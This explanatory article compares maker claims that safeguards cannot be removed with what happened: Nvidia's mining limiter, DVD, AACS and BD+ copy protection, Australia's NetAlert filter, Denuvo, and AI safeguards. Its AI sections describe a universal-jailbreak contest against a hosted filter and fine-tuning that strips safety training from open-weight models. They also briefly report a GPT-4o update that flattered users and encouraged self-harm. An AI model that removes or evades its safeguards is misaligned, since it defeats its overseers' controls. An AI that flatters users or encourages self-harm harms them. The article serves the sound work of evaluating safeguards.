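# Claims that a safeguard cannot be removed: what developers said and what happened

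## What it means to say a safeguard cannot be removed

In February 2021, the chipmaker Nvidia said of the cryptocurrency-mining limit on its upcoming RTX 3060 graphics card that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, a driver that Nvidia had published was lifting the limit on some machines. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* describes the company's attempt to withdraw the driver.

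A safeguard is a technical measure that a maker builds into a product to stop people who own or can access it from using it in certain ways. Makers of film discs, processors, web filters and AI models have used safeguards, and some have told the public that users could not remove them. A circumvention is any way of getting the blocked use. It includes deleting the safeguard, switching it off or working around it, even if the maker published the workaround by accident. Checking a maker's claim against what happened requires knowing exactly what the maker promised and what position the user was in, both of which vary greatly between products.

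### Four kinds of safeguard

Digital rights management (DRM) limits how customers copy or use films, games and other software. The maker typically delivers an encrypted film with a licence, and the player decrypts the film if the licence allows. The customer whom DRM is meant to restrict also owns the disc and the player, so the key and the film must both be present on the customer's own machine.

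A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed to protect code and data even from whoever operates the machine. The customer is the one who wants this protection. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company, for example, may want to keep patient records from that company's staff, who have physical access to the machines. The chip supplies an attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running, which the hospital can check remotely before it sends any data.

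A content filter is a separate program that blocks forbidden inputs or outputs. When parents install one on a home computer, the child who wants to get past it has direct access to the machine it runs on. AI companies run their filters on their own servers, so a user can only send text and read what comes back. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a hosted filter that screens both users' questions to the company's model Claude and Claude's answers for material on subjects such as chemical weapons.

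Whether users can remove such a filter depends on who hosts the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and change. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but users need not run it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling it trivial. The safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves. Ordinary safety training puts it there, but users can undo that with fine-tuning, which means further training of the finished model on new examples. Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's refusals, or its ignorance of a dangerous subject, survive such changes by anyone who downloads the model and so has a complete copy of it.

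Someone who holds a product can take it apart, and cryptographers have an old rule for that situation. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices, which too many people in an army carry for them to stay secret. He explicitly excluded the key, which the correspondents keep to themselves and can change. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

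Kerckhoffs's principle is a minimum for modern safeguards, since it tells the designer to assume that the attacker has read the design. It still allows the defender a secret key, but some of these products have no key or can't keep it secret. A disc player contains its key, and the customer has the player at home. An open-weight model has no key, because the download contains everything needed to run it. A company that hosts a filter can keep its workings private, and probably gains something by it, but under the principle it should not count that secrecy as part of the filter's strength.

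### What makers promise

Nvidia's first statement was an absolute claim because it set no limit on the attacker, the effort or the time. Failed attacks cannot prove such a claim, however many there are, because a single success would refute it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), a paper on defences against inputs crafted to fool AI models, compares showing that a defence is robust to proving a theorem. One has to show that no possible adversary can succeed, and until then one should assume by default that the defence is not robust. Even a proof covers only what its author thought to include. Nvidia pointed to a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware, but a flawless proof about that handshake would not have covered a driver that the company released by mistake.

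Other claims carry a time limit. *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* (Slashdot, July 2007) reported a prediction by Richard Doherty, a media analyst at Envisioneering Group, that BD+, a protection for Blu-ray discs, "won't likely be breached for 10 years". The prediction is qualified by "likely", and Slashdot got it secondhand from a forum post about a magazine. Such a claim can be confirmed only after the ten years have passed. Until then, there is only indirect evidence from how long similar protections lasted and how much attackers stand to gain.

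Kerckhoffs argued against accepting a time limit at all. He disagreed with some authorities of his day, who held that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that a message from a besieged town may stay important for days, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Anyone who offers a time limit should therefore also give evidence of how long the protected thing stays valuable and what else a break would expose.

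A maker can also limit the claim to a class of user, as Nvidia did when it revised its statement to "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver." Good support for such a claim would include tests by people with an ordinary owner's skills and tools, and a reason to think that ordinary owners will remain unable to remove the safeguard. The second is much harder to find, because an expert can do the difficult part once and publish a tool that everyone else only has to install. A claim about most users may also be true but irrelevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but its concern is with the few who are highly motivated.

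AI researchers now usually claim only that a safeguard resists a stated amount of effort. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of its filter, for a prize of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, which in that contest meant one approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. For open-weight models, effort is measured in fine-tuning steps, each a small update of the weights. The August 2024 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

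A claim that a safeguard withstands a given amount of fine-tuning should be backed by a test with an attack at least that large, preferably run by people who did not build the defence. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while second-party tests put the state of the art at several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common test suite, reports that studies in this field differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics, so one team's 5,000 steps may not be comparable with another's. According to Casper and colleagues, an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, it is false to say that an open-weight model's safeguard cannot be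 removed, and the useful question is how much effort the safeguard adds for an attacker.

### The threat model

Security researchers state the limits of a claim in a threat model, which lists the attackers and kinds of access that a defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says a threat model should specify the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that a defence published without these details is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

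Tamirisa and colleagues describe the attacker fairly fully. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights, wants to restore the dangerous knowledge or behaviour, and has a "reasonable" computing budget, for instance 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, because that person could train their own model without safeguards.

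A stated threat model also protects developers from being judged against claims they didn't make. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) asks critics who test a defence under a different threat model to make clear that the original claim still stands. By that rule, stripping the safeguard in 500 steps would show that Tamirisa and colleagues were wrong. Stripping it after 50,000 steps would reveal something useful about the model but wouldn't refute their claim, because their threat model doesn't cover attacks that long.

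### Counting how long a safeguard held

A safeguard's holding time is the time from its public release to its first publicly confirmed circumvention. Both the start point and the end point could be defined differently.

The time a safeguard lasted could instead be counted from the date of the claim. An Nvidia spokesman described the "secure handshake" on 18 February 2021, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, and the card went on sale a week later. Counting to the confirmed circumvention on 15 March, the limiter lasted 25 days from the claim or 18 from release. Release is usually the better starting point, because attackers can rarely do much before they have the product and a maker may repeat a claim for years.

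A removal also has to be confirmed to count. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) mentions several earlier rumours that the limiter had been defeated, none with any substance. The time to removal is therefore measured up to the point when outside testers ran the driver and saw the full mining rate, a result that AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* credits to the German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase.

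Whether a safeguard has been removed also depends on how much of it has to fail. Nvidia's driver lifted the limit only "in some configurations", so it was a partial circumvention. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its filter online for a week and invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. But 339 people got past the first question. The filter held for five days if defeating it means passing all eight questions, but presumably for much less time if a single forbidden answer is enough.

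A demonstration is also different from a usable tool. A researcher who shows a circumvention on stage proves that it exists, but customers may not change their behaviour until somebody publishes a program they can run. Both dates are worth giving where they are known. Neither date shows what people do in private. An attacker who profits from a circumvention has a strong reason to keep it secret, so a holding time is the longest the safeguard can have stood. For a safeguard that nobody has publicly broken, the record gives a minimum that is still growing.

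### How far one break reaches, and who can repair it

Holding time also doesn't measure how many people can use a circumvention. If every player of a given model contains the same secret, anyone who extracts it from one player can unlock the discs of all the others. Engineers call this "break once, break everywhere". If each device has its own secret, the same work unlocks only that device. Doherty was describing reach when he added that a breach of BD+ would affect "one film and one player". That limit protects films less than it suggests, because once a film has left one player unencrypted, people can copy and share it like any other file.

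As with the film, once one person removes the safeguard from an open-weight model and uploads the altered copy, nobody else needs any skill to use it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Open models can also expose hosted systems to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

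A company that hosts its model can update the filters, revoke a user's access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the company loses this control once users have downloaded the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Developers who release weights have to address such problems beforehand, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks them to assess the full range of variants that other people might make.

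Many products fall between those whose safeguards the developer can fully repair and those whose safeguards it can no longer change. Nvidia took its driver off its website, but other sites were already offering copies. DRM vendors often design their systems to accept updates, but an update doesn't protect films already in circulation. Hosted filters have a milder form of the same problem, because a fix can block future answers but can't retract earlier ones. Repair still changes how much the time to the first break matters. Anthropic left its filter unchanged throughout the 2025 demonstration, and noted that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filter and update it when they found a hole. The time from discovery to fix may matter more than the time to the first break if a safeguard is under active repair, but if its maker can no longer change it, the first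 break may well be permanent.

### Which cases become known

The public record is biased towards safeguards that failed, so a news search will turn up many more of them than safeguards that held. Microsoft launched the Xbox One games console in 2013, and TechSpot describes a demonstration at a 2026 conference as the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware-level defences. By that account, the defences held for about 13 years, far longer than the RTX 3060's 18 days, and they made headlines when they were breached.

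The wording of claims also biases the sample. Many developers never made an absolute claim. When Anthropic announced its filter, it wrote that the filter might not stop every universal jailbreak. Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, made only a comparative claim, calling the Xbox One the most secure product the company had ever produced. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* reports that even this provoked hackers. If boasts attract attackers, safeguards promoted with bold claims will be broken sooner than equally strong ones whose makers kept quiet, so a short holding time may partly reflect the boast. Conversely, a safeguard on a product that few people want to misuse can last for decades even if it is weak.

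Cases gathered from such a record can show whether a particular claim turned out true, how developers worded their claims, what kinds of mistake undid the safeguards, and how long the safeguards lasted, which ranges from days to more than a decade. To estimate the share of all safeguards that fail, or the odds that the next one will, someone would instead have to list everything released in a given period, including the products that never made the news, and follow each one.

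## Copy protection on discs, 1996 to 2009

### The DVD and DeCSS

The first DVD players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. Film studios wanted copy protection before they would use the new disc, so Toshiba and other companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS). A licensed player unlocked the encrypted film with a 40-bit key, which was short even for the time. The developers kept the specification confidential, against Kerckhoffs's advice, but they don't seem to have promised the public that nobody could break the system. In 2007 a Slashdot commenter jokingly attributed the claim "noone will EVER be able to copy dvds" to "Some CSS guy".

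In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, published DeCSS, a program anyone could download to decrypt DVDs on a computer without a licensed player. CSS, the encryption used on DVDs, had lasted just under three years. Johansen and two collaborators had taken a key from a software player whose maker had hidden it badly. Scientific American also cites a weakness in the cryptography.

Nobody could repair CSS, although it was designed to let studios make new discs that would ignore a manufacturer's leaked key. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) explains why this failed. The home-made cipher was so weak that attackers could get round the lockout. Better cryptography would probably not have saved it either, because customers would not have accepted discs that refused to play on a major brand. Manufacturers also had little reason to care about security,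 since they lost nothing when someone broke their players. Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, stopped auditing CSS players because the manufacturers only wanted a document showing that their product was not the "least secure" on the market. The company was patenting a replacement for CSS, so it had a reason to be harsh, but copying did become common. *DVD copying in the US, UK* (Healey, 2008) reported a survey in which about a third of respondents had copied a DVD in the previous six months.

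The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical measure that "effectively controls" access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. In January 2000 eight film studios sued people who were offering DeCSS on their websites. The defence argued that CSS was too weak to control anything effectively. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this in August 2000. He held that a measure is effective under the Act if in normal operation it requires a key or process that the copyright owner has authorised, however easily someone can break it. This gave a weak safeguard the same legal backing in the United States as a strong one. Kaplan's order took DeCSS off the defendants' sites, but copies stayed available elsewhere. A Finnish district court took the opposite view of CSS in 2007, though an appeal court later reversed it.

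### The music industry's challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record labels and technology companies, planned to mark recordings with a watermark, an inaudible signal meant to stop recording devices from copying them. In September 2000 its director, Leonardo Chiariglione, dared hackers in an open letter to break the candidate technologies for a prize of up to $10,000. Most makers of copy protection avoided this kind of outside test. SDMI did not claim that the technologies were unbreakable.

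The test was also easier on the technologies than real use would have been. Contestants had about three weeks, almost no documentation and no watermark detector. They sent altered recordings to SDMI's server, which reported whether the attack had worked. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported defeating all four watermarks in the test. Real attackers could have checked their own results with a detector, because every recording device needs one and, as Kocher and colleagues point out, someone will eventually take a device apart. Kocher and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a secure watermark of this type.

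To collect the prize, contestants had to agree to keep their methods secret. Felten's team gave up the money so it could publish. In April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) wrote to Felten that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew its paper from a conference in Pittsburgh later that month. In June the researchers asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The RIAA said it had never intended to sue. The team presented the paper in August, and a judge dismissed the case in November. SDMI had stopped work by then without choosing a technology.

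The public therefore got the result about four months late, and only because the researchers found lawyers. The DMCA exempts encryption research, but only if researchers first make a good-faith effort to get permission from the maker whose claim they want to check. Courts must also consider how the researchers shared their findings. The law also makes it harder to tell why a safeguard has no published break in the United States. The safeguard may be strong, or the people able to break it may have kept quiet on legal advice.

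### AACS and its revocations

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two high-definition successors to the DVD, reached shops between March and June 2006. Both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which corrected the worst faults of CSS. Each player could have its own set of keys. If attackers published one set, the licensing authority could revoke it so that those keys could not open future discs.

An outside evaluation, Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), had already pointed out that revocation protects only future films, and that the authority must first find out which player leaked. If an attack works on every player of a given model, the attacker can buy another, and the only full remedy is to revoke every player of that model, including those owned by honest customers. The evaluation also warned that the keys to individual films are small and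 easy to pass around, and that computer programs could use them to copy discs.

In December 2006, about nine months after HD DVD's release, a hacker who used the name muslix64 published a program for decrypting HD DVDs. *Blu-ray Cracked* (Schneier, 2007) reports that the same person had also broken Blu-ray's AACS protection by 26 January 2007. These early breaks worked disc by disc, but in February another hacker found a key that opened every disc then on sale, according to Schneier's *More AACS Cracking*. On 19 February SlySoft, a company in Antigua, began selling AnyDVD HD, which removed the protection in a few clicks. The licensing authority cited the DMCA in demanding that websites remove the published key, and internet users responded by posting it in thousands of other places.

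SlySoft's announcement, printed as *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (2007), described AACS as "previously uncrackable", but the company was advertising its own product. The closest claim from the HD DVD side stops short of saying that AACS could not be cracked. A reader of Freedom to Tinker, the blog Felten ran at Princeton, recalled an interview in which Mark Knox, a spokesman for HD DVD, had called AACS "nearly bulletproof".

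AACS's designers had expected breaks, so the fairer test was whether revocation would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Cracking HD DVD* (2007) was more hopeful than most critics because AACS, unlike CSS, could help identify the player behind a leak. In April the makers of the compromised software players began issuing updates, and the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) explained that these should force attackers to start from scratch. Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) replied that the benefit depended on how quickly attackers could extract new keys. If they needed only a few weeks, revoking the old keys would achieve little, and the post guessed that they would need about three.

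The authority was much slower. Its contracts gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice of a revocation, so the first discs to reject the leaked keys were not due until 22 May 2007. Customers who got copies early found that the old keys no longer worked, so the revocation technically succeeded. But in the week before the release date, SlySoft updated AnyDVD to copy the new discs. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* inferred that the company had extracted a key from a different player and kept it in reserve until the authority had revoked the leaked ones. The authority then had to begin another 90-day cycle.

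### How BD+ was meant to recover

Blu-ray had a further layer called BD+, based on the design in a paper by Kocher and colleagues, who assumed that attackers would succeed. They had "little optimism" that any complete copy protection system would survive unbroken for the life of a successful format. Their model was the credit card industry, which used insecure magnetic stripes but kept fraud below 0.1 per cent of sales by detecting it and responding.

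CSS and AACS put their rules in the player, where the studio could not easily change them. BD+ moved many of the rules to the disc. Every Blu-ray player contained a virtual machine, a simple simulated computer, and each protected disc carried a program for it to run. The program could examine the player's model, software and memory for signs of tampering. It could also hold instructions for unscrambling parts of the picture and sound, so skipping the program would leave the film damaged.

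When attackers broke a player, the studio could write a different program for its next disc. That program might block playback on the compromised player, repair the player's software, or require extra proof from the customer that the disc was genuine. Attackers would then have to study the new program, and the studio would not have to revoke honest customers' players.

Independent Security Evaluators judged BD+ a significant improvement on AACS alone, but called the protection "time-limited" and wrote that no system inside a customer's device can withstand all attacks. They thought delay was worth having because piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release. They named one way to bypass BD+ altogether, which was to extract a player's keys and imitate the player exactly in software, but considered it extremely unlikely if manufacturers designed their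 players carefully.

BD+'s backers mostly made limited claims about it. After the first AACS break, bit-tech's *AACS may be broken, but not BluRay* quoted an emailed statement that BD+ would let the format recover from major attacks "without revoking players or affecting legitimate users". Nate Lawson, one of the designers, wrote in a 2007 comment on bunnie's hardware blog that he hoped the system could adapt to attacks. On 28 June 2007 the joint venture that licensed BD+ announced that its specification and licensing programme were complete. Its press release (BD+ Technologies, 2007) quoted executives from five studios, who spoke of "stronger copy protection" and "an additional safeguard" but did not say how long the protection would last.

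### The ten-year forecast

The forecast that BD+ would last ten years came from Richard Doherty, the outside analyst, not from the developers. The earliest trace of it is the Slashdot item of 9 July 2007, eleven days after the licensing announcement. One commenter there quoted more of the magazine article behind the item. In it, Doherty compared BD+ to a door with six locks in a rough part of Los Angeles, which deters burglars even if nobody is sure that all the locks work. This is an argument for deterrence, and nothing in the quoted passages supports ten years or any other figure.

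As others repeated Doherty's forecast, they dropped his name and the word "likely". Audioholics' *BD+ Cracked?* (2007) wrote in December that "BD+ was claimed to be impenetrable for at least 10 years", without saying by whom. Slashdot's *Doom9 Researchers Break BD+* (2008) described a system "that was supposed to last 10 years". Tip and Trick's *Download AnyDVD HD 6.4.0.4 with Blu-ray Disc and HD DVD Support* attributed the claim to "the developers". SlySoft correctly named Doherty, in order to mock him, but one of its managers also called BD+ "previously 'unbreakable'", according to bit-tech's *SlySoft breaks BD+ DRM* (2008). Attackers, like vendors, gain from making a safeguard sound invincible, so a press release about a break is poor evidence of what the maker promised.

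### Breaks and repairs, 2007 to 2009

Twentieth Century Fox, the studio keenest on BD+, began putting it on discs in October 2007, according to Digital Trends. Legitimate customers had problems immediately. Audioholics describes slow loading and stuttering on many players, and two models, from Samsung and LG, that would not play the discs at all. Fox and the manufacturers blamed each other, but either way the assurance about legitimate users had failed before anyone broke the protection.

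SlySoft said at the end of October 2007 that it had cracked BD+. On 7 November it released a test version, claiming in the release notes that it could copy every BD+ title on sale. Users on the company's forum reported trouble with five films, and BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* noted that these made up most of the BD+ titles then available. In January 2008 a Fox employee still said that nobody had compromised BD+, according to Engadget's *BD+ has not been compromised, yet* (2008). BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* later called the company's 2007 claim "technically untrue", but acknowledged that copies would play under certain conditions.

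SlySoft released the finished product on 19 March 2008. In its announcement, which CDRLabs carried, the company pointed out that only eight months had passed since Doherty's statement. According to HITB's *Blu-ray's Reward* (2008), SlySoft also said that it had kept the break secret until Blu-ray had won its contest with HD DVD. That would have been a shrewd way to stop studios from switching formats, but the company had also promised a full version by the end of 2007, so it may simply have been late. BD+ had a holding time of a little over five months, counting from the first discs to the March product, or about a month if the November test version counts as a circumvention.

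Bender (2008), in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes*, found that the new AnyDVD worked on most titles but had trouble with two. Bender also found that Fox's newest disc, *Hitman*, kept its full protection because the studio had already changed the BD+ program, as the recovery mechanism was designed to allow. SlySoft's change log lists support for *Hitman* on 27 March, eight days after the new AnyDVD's release.

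In autumn 2008, volunteers on Doom9, an internet forum about video copying, published their own break of BD+ after several weeks of work. HITB's *BD+ busted* (2008) reports that they had recreated the virtual machine in software. This was close to the case that Independent Security Evaluators had thought extremely unlikely. It also made the workings of BD+ public, whereas previously only one company had sold a tool for breaking it.

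In late 2008, however, Macrovision, which had bought BD+ for $45 million in November 2007, released a new generation of BD+ programs that stopped both the volunteers' Doom9 software and AnyDVD. TechSpot reported that SlySoft had expected to need until February 2009 to deal with them but released an update on 29 December, about a month after they appeared. BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008) reported that some customers again complained that discs they had bought would not play.

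Studios then began using a separate program for every Blu-ray master. SlySoft needed log files from customers before it could support each new film, which it usually did within days. The company stopped selling lifetime updates and moved to annual subscriptions, a change that bit-tech's *SlySoft* (2008) attributed to the expense of attacking protection that kept changing. Then, at about the time that Paramount joined Fox in licensing BD+, another set of programs defeated AnyDVD as well. Slashdot's *BD+ Resealed Once Again* (2009), a reader's report of 1 July, counted 19 films that nobody could decrypt. The volunteers had got no further than the programs of the previous winter. The reader thought that neither side could win decisively and that only full-time professionals working for profit could keep beating BD+.

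BD+ did worse than AACS and much worse than CSS on the usual measure, time to the first break. Yet in the summer of 2009, almost two years after its first discs, it was again protecting new films, which CSS could not have done at any time after 1999. Doherty was wrong about the ten years, but the designers' more modest expectation, that attackers would break the system and studios would recover, was roughly right.

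### Whether delay was enough

Nobody has broken the cipher that AACS used, but AACS, like the other systems, had to put the key in the customer's player. Independent Security Evaluators concluded that anyone who can play a film on a legitimate player can eventually defeat most measures against misusing the film. Designers could only make attacks harder, by hiding the key better, changing it more often or checking the player more closely. Software players were the easiest targets because their owners could inspect them with ordinary programming tools.

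*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by the Microsoft employees Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, examined whether copy protection could stop people from sharing copies. It used "darknet" for all the networks and methods by which people do so, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. The paper assumed that some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying, that people will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. If all three assumptions hold, a protection that stops nearly everyone still fails to contain a film, because one person who gets past it can supply the rest. The paper concluded that publishers would have to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, and that strong protection could even hurt them by making the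 legal product less attractive.

Fox's films illustrated the first assumption. Engadget noted that high-quality copies were already circulating while BD+ was still largely intact, because other distributors had released the same films in Europe on HD DVD, which had only AACS. The strength of BD+ made no difference to anyone willing to download those copies. The playback failures of 2007 and 2008 also fit the paper's warning about legal products, since they affected paying customers.

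The defenders accepted much of this. Kocher and colleagues wrote that no player technology can eliminate piracy through file-sharing networks, but they argued that protection does not have to be perfect to be worth paying for. It can discourage casual copying and limit the rest to professional operations that investigators and courts can pursue. It can also protect a film during its first weeks on sale. Publishers of computer games later saw protecting early sales as the main purpose of their own DRM. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a delay is worth once a copy can spread from anywhere.

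BD+ had a mixed but respectable record of delaying copying from the disc itself. The first Fox titles went several months before a reliable copying tool appeared, and the discs of late 2008 went about a month. Both periods covered the weeks that Independent Security Evaluators thought mattered most. *Hitman* and the separately programmed discs of early 2009 went only days. BD+ also shifted the work of defeating it towards professionals, as Kocher and colleagues had hoped, but those professionals were in Antigua, where American studios had little legal power over them. It is much harder to tell whether the delay sold any more films, because that requires knowing how many would have sold without it.

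## Home filters, game protection and a mining limiter, 2007 to 2026

Two months before the first BD+ discs reached shops, the Australian government offered every family in the country a free web filter. Parents could install it on a home computer to block websites on a national blacklist and any others they chose. The filter was part of NetAlert, an online-safety programme with a budget of A$189 million that also paid for policing and public education. The person most likely to try to bypass the filter was a teenager using the family computer.

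### NetAlert's home filter

When the government announced the package on 10 August 2007, a journalist asked Prime Minister John Howard whether parents could now be totally confident about what went on behind a child's bedroom door. Howard said they could be "overwhelmingly more confident", but that nobody could ever provide 100 per cent protection. His communications minister, Helen Coonan, added that no technology was foolproof. She also promised that contracts would oblige the filter companies to keep upgrading their products (Howard, *Joint Doorstop Interview with Senator the Hon Helen Coonan, National Library, Canberra*, 2007). According to iTnews' *NetAlert helps public libraries*, the companies also had to discourage circumvention.

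The government released the filter on Tuesday 21 August. By Saturday the Herald Sun, a Melbourne newspaper, was reporting that Tom Wood, aged 16, had got past it in just over 30 minutes. Higginbottom and Packham (2007), in *Student cracks $84m porn filter*, wrote that he showed the paper how to deactivate the filter while leaving its icon on the screen, so that parents would think it was still running. After the paper contacted the government, officials added a second, Australian-designed filter called Integard to the website on the Friday, and Wood bypassed it within 40 minutes. Pyburne and Jolly (2014), writing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, confirm that the first bypass took about half an hour but date the report to the day after the launch. By the newspaper's dates, Wood had bypassed the first filter within four days of its release and the second within about a day.

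Coonan at first called this an "unconfirmed report". She compared filters to seatbelts and said the government had always known that teenagers would take them as a challenge (iTnews, *Coonan says 'better to have filtering than not' after teen hack*). On 7 September, after Wood helped retest the filters, she accepted that he had got round one but denied that he had hacked it. She explained that Wood had administrator privileges on the computer and used another program to override the password (Desmond, 2007, *Fed*, Australian Associated Press). She acknowledged that other children might have done the same.

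The distinction between hacking and bypassing a filter helps the engineers who have to fix it, but the child reaches the blocked sites either way. Coonan's explanation also showed that the filter was meant for homes where only the parents had administrator rights, which the August announcement had not mentioned. Presumably many families had never set up their computers that way. Howard's claim about 100 per cent protection was modest, and the episode did not contradict it. His claim about confidence held up less well, because a parent who saw the icon could not tell that the filter was off.

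The figure in the headlines' "$84 million filter" was the scheme's budget, which Higginbottom and Packham put at A$84.4 million and Pyburne and Jolly at A$84.8 million. According to *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009), the government's reply to a Senate committee, the government had spent A$39.6 million on the whole programme by the end of June 2008, including A$11.5 million on the filters, their website and a call centre. A new government closed the scheme to new users at the end of 2008, six months early. The senator who asked for the figures said that the scheme had issued 163,000 licences and gave two departmental estimates of those still in use, 29,000 and 26,000. If either is right, only about one licence in six was still in use, so disuse probably left more children unfiltered than circumvention did.

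### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia had much more control over its product than the Australian government had over family computers, and it made a much bolder claim. The limiter on the RTX 3060 halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Nvidia's "secure handshake" relied on digital signatures, which let the card check that its driver and firmware came from Nvidia and were unaltered.

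Outsiders were more doubtful. In *Nvidia* (2021), published in the week of the claim, Tom's Hardware expected that somebody would eventually find a workaround. It thought a leak from a card manufacturer or someone else in the supply chain was more likely than firmware written from scratch, and guessed that the workaround would come too late to matter. It was wrong about the timing but nearly right about the source, because the driver that lifted the limit came from Nvidia itself, which had released it to developers and to people testing early versions of Windows. The driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature, as AnandTech explained, so the card accepted it and nobody had to break the handshake.

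The limiter had lasted 18 days from the card's release, or 25 from the claim. bit-tech reported that the German site HardwareLuxx measured more than 41 million hashes a second with the new driver, up from 21.7 million before. A hash is one attempt at the calculation that miners compete to solve. PC Watch had already reached about 35 million with a modified driver and modified firmware, and seems to have taken this for a hack, but Nvidia's own unmodified driver was faster.

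Some of the protection survived. In a machine with several cards, only the main one ran at full speed unless the owner got past further checks. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, but small miners still had good reason to install it. AnandTech put the profit from an unthrottled card at about $5 a day, so a card bought at the official price of $329 would have paid for itself in roughly ten weeks. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, in Tom's Hardware, mentioned copies of it. The driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it.

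The limiter was meant to make the card unattractive to miners, but Nvidia's revised claim was only that end users could not remove it from the driver. That claim was arguably still true, because Nvidia had removed the limiter itself. PC Gamer joked along these lines that the limiter had been unhackable.

In May 2021 Nvidia introduced a new limiter on a revised RTX 3060 and several faster cards, which it sold as "Lite Hash Rate" models. The leaked driver did not work on these cards. By August, mining programs could run them at about 70 per cent of full speed without removing the limiter. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on nearly all of them. That September Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

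### Denuvo and the first weeks of sales

Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells Anti-Tamper, a program that publishers build into PC games to stop people from running unauthorised copies. The company has usually made only limited claims about how well the program works. In early 2017, after pirates cracked Resident Evil 7 within a week of its release, Denuvo's marketing director, Thomas Goebl, told Eurogamer that the company had always presented the product as hard to crack, not as uncrackable. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes the aim of such software as protecting sales in the first weeks, when the biggest games make most of their money.

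The time it takes to crack games protected by Denuvo has varied widely. According to Tom's Hardware, crackers took about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. An upgrade then kept them out for about a year and a half, and the main groups almost gave up. In 2017 they were again releasing copies on launch day. Denuvo added another layer of disguise to its code in 2018, and a single game could then take weeks or months to crack, until crackers caught up in 2019. From 2020 to 2025 apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were working on cracking current versions, and most protected games stayed uncracked. BD+'s effectiveness had also risen and fallen, but Denuvo's longest period of success lasted several times as long.

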